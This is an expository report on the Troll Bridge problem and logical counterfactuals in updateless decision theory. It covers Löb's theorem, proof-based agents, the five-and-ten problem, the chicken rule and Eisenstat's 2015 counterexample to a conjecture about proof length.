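# Troll Bridge and the problem of logical counterfactuals in updateless decision theory

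## The puzzle and the ideas it rests on

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. Its agent can read its own program and prove theorems about what that program does. The problem tests what such an agent should suppose when it judges an action it may never take. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat found the underlying example in 2015. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of artificial agents, wrote the standard exposition, *Troll Bridge* (2019). The problem matters most for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under that theory, an agent should consider what would follow if its own algorithm returned each candidate output. A deterministic algorithm returns only one output in a given situation, so all but one of these suppositions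 contradict mathematics.

### The bridge and the troll

A traveller wants to cross a stream. A troll lives under the bridge and will blow it up with the traveller on it only if the traveller crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The traveller can also go through the water, which is safe but worse than crossing the bridge successfully. Demski assigns +10 to crossing the bridge successfully, 0 to going through the water and −10 to the explosion.

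In the simplest version, the traveller is a program that reasons in a fixed system of arithmetic and acts on what it can prove there. The troll destroys the bridge under the program only if that system contains a contradiction. Mathematicians have good reason to think it doesn't, so the bridge would hold.

The program takes the stream. This choice is unsurprising, because no such program can prove that its own logic is free of contradiction, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. The reason for the choice is odd, because the program proves that if it crosses, it gets −10. It is therefore certain of the explosion, when one would expect it to treat the bridge as a risk of unknown size. Demski objects that the program should be unsure what would happen, and that it reasons as though stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Much of the later argument is about whether this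 reasoning is faulty.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Decision theories differ in how they interpret "if I do this". The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent facing two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

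| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times out of 100, whichever choice the agent makes.

An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what it would expect on learning that it will take that action, so it weights each outcome by the outcome's probability given the action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and the agent therefore takes one box.

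Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would cause. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. Let p be the probability that the million is already there. Then taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both. Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea behind CDT in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978. The idea is to replace the probability of the outcome given the action with the probability of a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do this, that would happen". Brian Hedden has since suggested that "counterfactual decision theory" would be a better name.

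The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the million, if it is there, was there before the choice. Some add that a rational person who expected to face such a predictor would try to become disposed to take one box, even though taking one box would still be irrational when the moment came. This position is uncomfortable because it recommends becoming someone who will choose irrationally.

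That discomfort motivates updateless decision theory (UDT). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces UDT to two ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a policy, a plan for every possible observation, using the beliefs it had before observing anything. This makes little difference in Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. The second idea is to change what the agent supposes when it considers an alternative. A CDT agent supposes a different physical movement and holds fixed whatever that movement does not cause. A UDT agent supposes that its decision algorithm has a different output, and so a different result wherever anything in the world runs or correctly simulates that algorithm.

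If the predictor simulates the agent and is wrong once in 100 cases, then supposing that the algorithm returns "one box" changes the prediction as well as the choice. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, describes the same reasoning in timeless decision theory, a close relative of UDT. There, the algorithm's output is a single logical fact that underlies both the prediction and the act.

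Those figures are the same as EDT's, so Newcomb's problem cannot show whether a conditional probability or a supposition about the algorithm is the right tool. The two can disagree when an action is evidence of something that no copy of the algorithm produced. Suppose a medical condition causes both a habit and an early death. Early death is more likely given the habit, and a simple evidential calculation counts this against the habit. But the condition does not compute the agent's algorithm, so a supposition about the algorithm's output may leave the condition unchanged. This is uncertain because such suppositions, called logical counterfactuals, had no agreed definition. Soares and Fallenstein report that no fully satisfactory formal account of them existed when they wrote.

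### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence "if I cross, the bridge explodes" can mean at least three things. As a material implication, the "if" of elementary logic, it is false only if I cross and the bridge survives, so it is true whenever I do not cross. As a conditional probability, it describes how likely the explosion is among the cases in which I cross. As a counterfactual, it describes what would happen if I crossed, whether or not I do.

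A made-up record shows how much these can differ. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only when a drunk traveller crosses, and rebuilds it overnight. A hardy man passes by on 200 days. On one day he crosses drunk, and the bridge explodes. On another he crosses sober, and nothing happens. On the other 198 he is sober and wades through the stream.

The material implication "if he crosses, the bridge explodes" is false only on the day he crosses sober, so it holds on 199 days out of 200, or 99.5 per cent. The bridge explodes on one of the two days he crosses, so the conditional probability is 50 per cent. The counterfactual holds only on the day he is drunk, or 0.5 per cent of days, because on every other day the troll would have let him pass.

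This example is not paradoxical. If the man knows that he is sober, the conditional probability is also correct, since no sober crossing in the record ends badly. An evidential reasoner can often avoid this kind of mistake by conditioning on more of what it knows about itself. The agent in Troll Bridge cannot do this, because its counterpart to sobriety is the consistency of its own logic, which it cannot prove within that logic.

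EDT uses the conditional probability. CDT and UDT use counterfactuals but differ on what to hold fixed. The agent in the simplest version of Troll Bridge uses material implications that it can prove. For most human decisions, the choice among these hardly matters. Someone deciding whether to touch a hot stove does not yet know what she will do, and "if I touch it, I get burned" is a safe guide on any of these readings.

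An agent with access to its own source code faces a harder problem. A program can contain a full description of itself through a trick called quining. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this trick to build players that reason about one another's code. If such a program is deterministic, its choice is a mathematical fact, like the digits of π. If the agent works out that it will take the stream, it can then prove "if I cross, the bridge explodes", and just as easily "if I cross, the bridge turns to gold", because a material implication is true whenever its "if" clause is false.

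The conditional probability of exploding given crossing doesn't help either, because it is the probability of crossing and exploding divided by the probability of crossing, and both are now zero. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) identify this division of zero by zero as the point where ordinary expected-utility calculations fail.

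The remaining option is the counterfactual, which was supposed to make sense of untaken actions. On Stalnaker's analysis, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the nearest possible world where its supposition holds. But no possible world contains this very program with a different output for the same input, just as none contains an even number between 2 and 4. The analysis makes every counterfactual true when its supposition holds in no world, again including the one in which the bridge turns to gold. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent needs "counterlogicals", conditionals that stay informative when their supposition is logically impossible, and that this requirement rules out most existing accounts.

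It is not enough to keep the agent unsure of its own choice so that no action has probability zero, as an example from Soares and Fallenstein shows. In the example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had hit its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad to it. The conditional probability is well defined, but it reflects what sort of agent would take the action, when the agent needs to know what taking it would achieve. An agent that sees crossing the bridge as a sign of broken logic is in a similar position.

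### Arithmetic that reasons about its own proofs

The agent proves theorems in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. PA's formulas are only about numbers, but we can assign a code number to every formula and every proof. The relation between a proof and the formula it proves then becomes a relation between numbers, which PA can express. We can code programs and their outputs in the same way, so PA can prove theorems about the agent and the troll.

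In this report, ¬P means "not P", and P → Q means "if P, then Q" as a material implication. □P is the arithmetical statement that PA proves P. ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0". So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

Consistency matters to the traveller because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that crossing is worth +10, and also that crossing is worth −10 or a million. An agent that crossed because of such a proof would have no real reason to cross, and the troll tests for exactly this case.

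Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, puts this test out of the agent's reach. In words, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. In symbols:

If PA does not prove ⊥, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥.

Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in his textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* that a theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom doesn't help either. Barasz and colleagues call the resulting theory PA+1. It trivially proves ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency, so the problem returns if the troll tests PA+1 instead of PA.

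Löb's theorem is less well known and does more of the work in Troll Bridge. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb's answer, three years later, covers far more than those sentences. If PA proves that the provability of P would make P true, then PA already proves P:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA also proves a version of this about itself, which one writes □(□P → P) → □P.

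Suppose a patient knows only that a pill will work if she becomes convinced that it works. Most people would say that she has no grounds for conviction yet. Löb's theorem gives a different result for PA, with "proved" in place of "convinced". Whenever PA can prove that a proof of a claim would make the claim true, it can also prove the claim.

The theorem also limits how far PA can prove its own soundness. PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P, even though everything PA proves about the numbers is true, as far as anyone can tell. For instance, unless PA is inconsistent, it does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

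The proof uses some facts about provability. If PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, and PA can prove this general fact about itself. PA also proves that whenever A → B and A are provable, B is provable. Finally, a technique of Gödel's lets us construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → P ("if S is provable, then P"). Now assume that PA proves □P → P.

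1. Reason inside PA, and suppose that S is provable. Then □S → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to S. The statement □S is also provable, because whatever is provable is provably so. Together these make P provable. PA has now proved □S → □P.
2. By assumption PA proves □P → P. Chained to the previous line, this gives □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S. So PA proves S.
4. Since PA proves S, it also proves □S.
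5. From □S → P and □S, PA proves P.

Schwarz compares Löb's argument to Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Ordinary reasoning about it seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable" and works only for those P that meet the assumption, so it yields a theorem rather than an absurdity.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The negation of a statement is equivalent to the claim that the statement implies a contradiction, so PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore meet the assumption of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of P, and so it would prove ⊥.

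In Troll Bridge, P is the material implication "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes". Given the agent's program and the troll's rule, PA can prove □P → P, that is, that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the agent is certain of P. The theorem as stated here sets no limit on the length of a proof, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues note that there are versions of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, so a finite search does not by itself exempt an agent from Löb's theorem.

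## Agents that act on proofs, and why they need a safeguard (2009–2014)

Löb's theorem matters for an agent that chooses its actions by searching for proofs because, unlike a mathematician who only reads proofs, the agent can make a proved statement true through its choice. The first designs for such agents filled a gap in updateless decision theory as Wei Dai originally described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

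Dai imagines an AI's decision algorithm, S, that has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and observations. The universe is a program that runs S. For each possible output, S estimates how the programs it cares about would run given that output, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The estimate is the difficult part, because what a program would do if S returned Y is a mathematical question, and Dai regarded uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. He assumed that S could call a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but did not specify its contents.

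### Proofs in place of intuition

A year later Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on the forum LessWrong, replaced the subroutine with a search for proofs. His post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) builds on Dai's theory and on an idea of Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum. The world is a program U that takes no input and returns a utility. It calls the agent, a program A, which can read the source code of both. The agent is thus part of the world it reasons about, unlike the agents that Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic", which stand outside their environment. Newcomb's problem becomes a few lines of code, where output 1 means taking only the opaque box and output 2 means taking both:

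```
U():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    if A() = 2: return transparent + opaque
    otherwise:  return opaque
```

A = a means "the agent's output is a", and U = u means "the world's output is u". The agent looks through all proofs up to some fixed length for theorems of the form A = a → U = u. It then picks the theorem with the largest u and returns the corresponding a. Here two such theorems have short proofs: A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both follow from the text of U, whatever the code of A is. The agent picks the first theorem, so it returns 1 and takes one box.

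Slepnev calls the reason this works "very weird". The agent has only one output, so one of the two theorems has a false "if" clause and would still be true with any other payoff. Why doesn't the agent also prove that taking both boxes pays a billion?

Suppose the agent did find a proof that U returns a billion if it takes both boxes. A billion would be the largest number on offer, so the agent would take both boxes, and U would return 1,000. Running A and U is a finite calculation, and PA can verify the result of any finite calculation, so PA would prove both that U returns 1,000 and that it returns a billion. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof.

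Consistency rules out understated payoffs less directly. Suppose the agent proved both A = 2 → U = 0 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Since U has only one output, the agent could conclude that A = 2 is impossible. It could then prove A = 2 → U = 1,000,000,000, and the previous argument applies. So if the length limit allows these extra steps, each action has exactly one provable payoff.

One reader of the post wondered why the agent needs proofs, when it could replace the call to A in U with a constant, run the result for each possible constant, and choose the best. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives an example where this fails. The predictor runs a program B, whose code looks nothing like A's but whose output is always the same as A's. Replacing the call to A doesn't change B's forecast, so taking both boxes seems to add $1,000, just as it does for a CDT agent. An agent that can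 prove A = B finds that the forecast changes with its choice. Nesov concludes that the agent should infer from the code where its decision makes a difference, rather than be given a list of those places as part of the problem.

Nesov calls a set of theorems that recommends an action a "moral argument". At least one of the implications in it is vacuous, but the agent cannot tell which. *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) explains what would happen if it could. An agent that has proved A = 2, and still has time left, can prove that A = 1 leads to a payoff of 100,000, even if the true payoff is 1,000. It would then return 1, contradicting what it had proved. The agent's options look like consistent possible worlds only while it does not know which one it will take.

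### The five-and-ten problem

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev objected that this design's fixed limit on proof length was a magic constant, which nobody could derive from the world program. But removing the limit creates a different problem, because the agent may stop at a "silly" theorem before it reaches the serious one. It can then make the silly theorem true by acting on it.

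Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that such proofs threaten UDT. The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and U pays it whatever it takes. Suppose the agent takes $5 if PA proves, for some x greater than y, that taking $5 yields x and taking $10 yields y, and otherwise takes $10. This rule looks cautious because the agent gives up the $10 only if it has a proof that taking $5 is better. For simplicity, suppose the agent can always find out whether such a proof exists.

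Let P be the statement "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", that is, (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Reason inside PA, and suppose that P is provable.
2. Then PA proves a comparison in which 5 does better than 10, because 5 is greater than 0. By its rule, the agent takes 5.
3. U pays 5 to an agent that takes 5. So A = 5 → U = 5 is true.
4. An agent that takes 5 does not take 10. So A = 10 → U = 0 has a false "if" clause, and it is true as well.
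5. Therefore P is true. PA has now proved □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. So there is a proof that favours 5, and the agent takes 5.

Every step is valid, and P is a true statement about this agent. The agent can also prove A = 10 → U = 10 by reading the code of U, and the two theorems about 10 do not conflict, because it never takes 10. A proof like that of P is spurious, meaning that it is valid but its conclusion about an action holds only because the agent does not take that action. Slepnev's 2010 agent would avoid this outcome if its limit were high enough, because it collects all the proofs it can find before acting. It would find A = 10 → U = 10 and prefer the larger number.

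In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev showed that the trouble can come from whatever supplies the proofs, rather than from the rule that favours proofs recommending 5. His agent receives a proof from a separate program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action; otherwise it solves the problem some other way. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The supplier searches only for a proof that if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it takes any other action it gets at most 5. If such a proof exists, the supplier finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the statement is true. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so by Löb's theorem a proof does exist, and the agent ends up with 5.

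This result matters for Dai's unspecified subroutine because a source of mathematical advice can lead the agent to a bad action even if it gives only valid arguments and nobody designed it maliciously. Suppose that U runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A proof that 10 is available has to work through that calculation, but the spurious proof can ignore it, because the calculation is in a branch of the program that never runs. A subroutine that reasonably starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious one first. Slepnev adds that if the long branch paid 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

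Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when this happens in one simple class of agents. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, checks whether PA proves that the action yields each one, and records the first that passes. If PA proves that the agent won't take the action, every payoff passes, so the agent records the first one on the list.

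In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes 5 if its list for 10 begins with 0 and its list for 5 begins with 5. If PA proves A = 5, it also proves A ≠ 10, so the agent records 0 for taking 10. The agent records 5 for taking 5, and so it takes 5. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, and by Löb's theorem it proves A = 5. If both lists begin with 10, the agent takes 10, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If the list for 5 begins with −1 and the list for 10 begins with 0, the agent also takes 10, but only after proving that taking 5 would cost it a dollar.

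The argument relies on the agent's knowledge of its own search order. PA must be able to derive "the agent will find that proof before any other about 10" from "there is a proof that 10 yields 0". That step is not always available, because if it were, the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that acts on proofs.

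### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy is to have the agent do the opposite of what it can predict. Before it compares payoffs, it checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. People call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. By his own account, which Slepnev confirmed, Nesov had put the rule in explicit form by April 2011. Slepnev's post of that December combined it with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Since a program can search for a proof of a given statement and stop when it finds one, the oracle can also report whether PA proves the statement. The agent no longer needs a limit on the length of proofs:

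```
A():
    1. For each action a:
           if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a.
    2. For each action a:
           find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u".
           If there is none for some action, give up.
    3. Return the action with the highest u.
```

This is the standard proof-based agent, and later work calls it modal UDT when it is written in the logic of provability.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent checks 10 first, and suppose again that P is provable. PA also proves the true statement A = 10 → U = 10. Since P includes A = 10 → U = 0, and U cannot be both 10 and 0, PA proves A ≠ 10. The agent finds this proof in step 1 and takes 10. It receives 10, so A = 10 → U = 0 is false, and so is P. PA therefore proves □P → ¬P, whereas Löb's theorem requires □P → P. If PA did prove P, it would also prove □P, and from that ¬P,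 so a consistent PA does not prove P.

An agent whose logic is sound, meaning that it proves only truths about the numbers, always gets past step 1. It never has to carry out its seemingly absurd threat to take an action, even one worth nothing, just because it has proved that it won't. If PA proved that the agent would not take a certain action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false, which a sound logic can't do.

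Slepnev's post at first described such a failure as making the logic inconsistent, but he changed the word to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. Consistency is enough to rule out the failure for the first action the agent checks. If PA refutes that action, the agent takes it, and PA can verify that it does, which is a contradiction. But a consistent theory can still fail on later actions. Suppose the agent reasons in PA with □⊥ added as an axiom. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this theory is consistent if PA is, but it wrongly proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that it can refute anything, including the first action, so it also proves that the agent will take the first action under the chicken rule and won't take the second. In fact the theory doesn't refute the first action, so the agent moves on, finds that the second is refuted, and takes it regardless of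 its utility.

PA is sound as far as anyone can tell, so an agent that uses it should never trigger the rule. But the agent cannot prove this about itself. An inconsistent theory refutes every action, so a proof in PA that some action is not refuted would also prove PA consistent. The agent therefore cannot rule out that step 1 will decide what it does.

### What the safeguard guarantees

The optimality result requires that PA is sound, that the agent has its oracle, and that for every action a there is some u for which PA proves A = a → U = u. Under these conditions, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest payoff and receives that payoff.

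To prove this, suppose that in Newcomb's problem PA proved that taking one box yields 42. PA also proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000, so it would prove that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound. By the same reasoning, PA cannot prove two different payoffs for the same action in any problem that meets the conditions. The agent then picks the action with the highest provable payoff. Since it takes that action, the "if" clause of the corresponding theorem is true, and because PA is sound, the agent receives that payoff.

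Slepnev describes "optimal" here as relative to the agent's formal system. The agent compares the payoffs that PA assigns to its actions, and the result does not establish what the payoff of an untaken action would have been. Benson-Tilsen adds assumptions that provide an independent standard. He requires that the world's payoff depend only on which action the agent takes, so that two agents that act alike always receive the same payoff. The payoff of an untaken action is then what another agent would get by taking it. He also requires that PA can prove these true payoffs. In such a world, a proof-based agent that plays chicken takes the action with the highest payoff.

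In Benson-Tilsen's class of agents, playing chicken means starting every list with the highest conceivable payoff. If PA refuted an action, the agent would record that payoff for it and end up taking a refuted action. He argues that no other search order guarantees the best action when one knows only which actions and payoffs are possible. With another order, an agent may still choose well, but some assignment of payoffs would make it choose badly. He summarises the result as "playing chicken is the only way to win", though it covers only agents that search for proofs in the way he describes.

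Two of the conditions are restrictive. No ordinary computer can act as a halting oracle, so a real agent would have to return to a limit on its search. And in many problems, often including games between agents with unequal payoffs, there are actions for which PA proves no payoff. In these games, each agent must predict the other to know an action's payoff. Slepnev explained in the discussion of his 2010 post that proving such an agent will make a particular choice means proving that its search won't find another theorem with a higher payoff, which amounts to assuming that its logic is consistent. The agent in the pseudocode gives up in these cases, and Slepnev declined to call it optimal there.

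### An implication in place of a counterfactual

The agent decides by comparing material implications that it can prove. This causes no problem for the action it takes, since the "if" clause is true and the agent gets the stated payoff. For any other action, the "if" clause is false, so the implication is true whatever payoff it states. If the agent takes 10, then "if I take 5, I get 5" and "if I take 5, I get a million" are both true, and the only difference is that PA proves only one of them.

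A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example in which a bad adviser misleads an agent with true statements. Suppose that U is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and that the adviser is nearly certain that "action 1 yields 1" and "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are then true as material implications, the first because the agent did not take action 1, so checking whether they are true would not expose the adviser. Requiring proofs instead of true statements helps only while the agent's own choice is unprovable, which the chicken rule is meant to ensure. Slepnev describes the oracle as keeping determinism just beyond what the formal system can prove.

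In 2010 Slepnev hoped that such results might someday remove the need for a separate theory of counterfactuals, though he noted that his method worked only for counterfactuals about oneself. By 2014 the construction looked more provisional. Soares and Fallenstein present proof search as one of two attempts to formalise the kind of reasoning that UDT needs; the other uses graphical models. Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also thinks it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the rule.

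The chicken rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent evaluates a policy by conditioning on the statement that its algorithm follows that policy. The equivalent of a spurious proof is then conditioning on a statement with probability zero, and the natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action immediately if its probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen points out that in one leading framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

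More fundamentally, the rule prevents some bad proofs without explaining what makes a counterfactual good. Fallenstein later found a problem in which an agent that follows the rule still associates an odd consequence with the better action and rejects it. Slepnev had acknowledged the gap in his 2011 post, writing that nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one. A reader suggested that a conditional might be silly if its shortest proof works by refuting its "if" clause. Slepnev replied that others had already proposed this, and that he could defeat such a test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any proof that the agent behaves well would then have to depend on the order in which the agent lists its proofs, and he knew of no way to reason formally about that.

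## The 2015 conjecture about short proofs, and its counterexample

Slepnev had doubted the idea of judging a conditional by its proof, but it returned four years later as a comparison between two proofs. Nine people met in Berkeley from 4 to 6 May 2015 to work on logical decision theory, according to *Research Workshops*, a list kept by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They included Eisenstat, Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles.

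Garrabrant made a conjecture there about any supposition φ, such as "the agent takes 10", and any candidate consequence ψ:

If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

### Why short proofs looked promising

If the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes 5, then A = 10 → U = 10 and A = 10 → U = 0 are both true. The first has a proof of a few lines because it follows from the definition of U. The second is true only because the agent does not take 10, so its proof has to show that, which may require working through the agent's whole calculation. When it does, the sensible conditional has the shorter proof.

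Even short spurious proofs do not obviously refute the conjecture. A typical spurious proof quickly refutes φ. Both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ follow from ¬φ in a single step, so both have short proofs and the conjecture does not apply. A counterexample needs a wrong conditional φ → ψ with a short proof that does not refute φ. The participants failed to find one so often that they started calling the conjecture "the Trolljecture".

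Garrabrant deliberately left three terms informal, and he explained one of them, "legitimate counterfactual consequence", only by examples. In one example, a fast algorithm for the logic puzzle 3SAT would yield fast algorithms for a very large class of problems, which is written P = NP. "P = NP" is therefore a legitimate consequence of "3SAT has a fast algorithm", and "P ≠ NP" is not, whichever of the two is true. In another example, Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one.

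He suggested reading "much shorter" as "half as long" until someone found a case where the exact ratio mattered. He also did not say which formal system the proofs should be in. He wanted to exclude counterexamples in which φ → ¬ψ has no proof in PA but has a very short one in a stronger system, and that short proof is the reason for rejecting ψ. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, not a definition of counterfactuals, so it allows for legitimate ones that no comparison of proofs would pick out.

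### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat found a counterexample soon afterwards. His first version used modal UDT with the chicken rule, and its proof relied on a theorem about self-referential formulas that he himself found opaque. Eisenstat (2015), in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, replaced it with a simpler agent:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
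        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise:           return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

Action 2 always yields 5, so the agent only has to find out whether action 1 yields more. Demski later retold this problem with a bridge, where crossing takes the place of action 1.

PA proves that action 1 yields 0. To show this, let T be PA with the extra axiom "A = 1 and U ≠ 0". The argument shows that T proves its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Gödel's second theorem for every sufficiently strong theory whose axioms a program can list, so the theorem applies to T as well as PA. T is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA disproves the extra axiom.

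1. Reason inside T. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would pay 0. By the extra axiom, the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. So PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds. So PA also proves A = 1.
4. Suppose PA proved A = 1 → U = 0 as well. Then it would prove both U = 10 and U = 0, which contradicts step 1. So PA does not prove A = 1 → U = 0.
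5. The statement A = 1 → U = 0 is the negation of T's extra axiom. Adding an axiom to PA causes a contradiction only if PA refutes that axiom, and by step 4 it does not. So T is consistent.
6. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent.
7. Therefore PA refutes the extra axiom, which means that PA proves A = 1 → U = 0.

So the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. If it found a proof that action 1 yields 10, it would take action 1. PA could verify this, and would then prove both U = 10 and U = 0.

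PA proves A = 1 → U = 0 but not the opposite conditional, A = 1 → U ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since PA can prove this implication, a proof of A = 1 → U ≠ 0 would give PA a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PA therefore does not refute A = 1 either.

The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. It also implies that PA would be inconsistent in that case, since PA proves A = 1 → □⊥ and does not prove A = 1 → ¬□⊥. Both conclusions look wrong, because PA is consistent and action 1 pays 10 when PA is consistent. Eisenstat allows that someone might be less sure and put some probability on each payoff. Even so, it would be surprising if a good theory of counterfactuals assigned certainty to the less plausible payoff.

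Eisenstat points to step 2 of the proof to answer the possible objection that intuition is unreliable about a case this strange. In that step, the success of the proof search is inferred from the action. The search causes the action, so the proof reasons from an effect to its cause. This is valid logic, like inferring from a ringing alarm that someone set it off, but it does not describe what taking the action would cause.

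Causal models have a standard way of preventing such inferences. A Bayesian network represents variables as points, with arrows from causes to effects. To find what would follow from setting a variable to some value, one cuts the arrows that lead into it and keeps those that lead out. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring rain, because the push cuts the needle's link to the air pressure. Here, the method would cut the link from the proof search to the action and leave PA's consistency unchanged. Eisenstat concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of this operation for logical facts. The workshop's participants had tried to interpret the conjecture in terms of causal networks while it still looked plausible, but that did not quite work either.

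One could object that the conjecture compares the lengths of two shortest proofs, and here one of the proofs does not exist. One can call its length infinite, but Eisenstat also gives a version in which both conditionals have proofs, where the agent searches only proofs of length up to some n. PA still proves A = 1 → U = 0 by the argument above, and the length of that proof grows only in proportion to log n. PA now also proves A = 1 → U = 10, because tracing the agent's full computation shows that it returns 2, so A = 1 is false. That proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

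Raising n from a million to a billion makes the first proof about 50% longer, while the minimum length of the second grows a thousandfold. With a large enough n, the first proof is therefore "much shorter" by any reasonable standard, and the conjecture still gives the wrong payoff.

### A second example, and counterfactuals relative to knowledge

The payoff in Eisenstat's problem depends explicitly on whether PA is consistent, but Fallenstein had already found a problem without this explicit dependence. In Fallenstein's problem, action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets 10, because PA cannot have proved that the agent does not take it.

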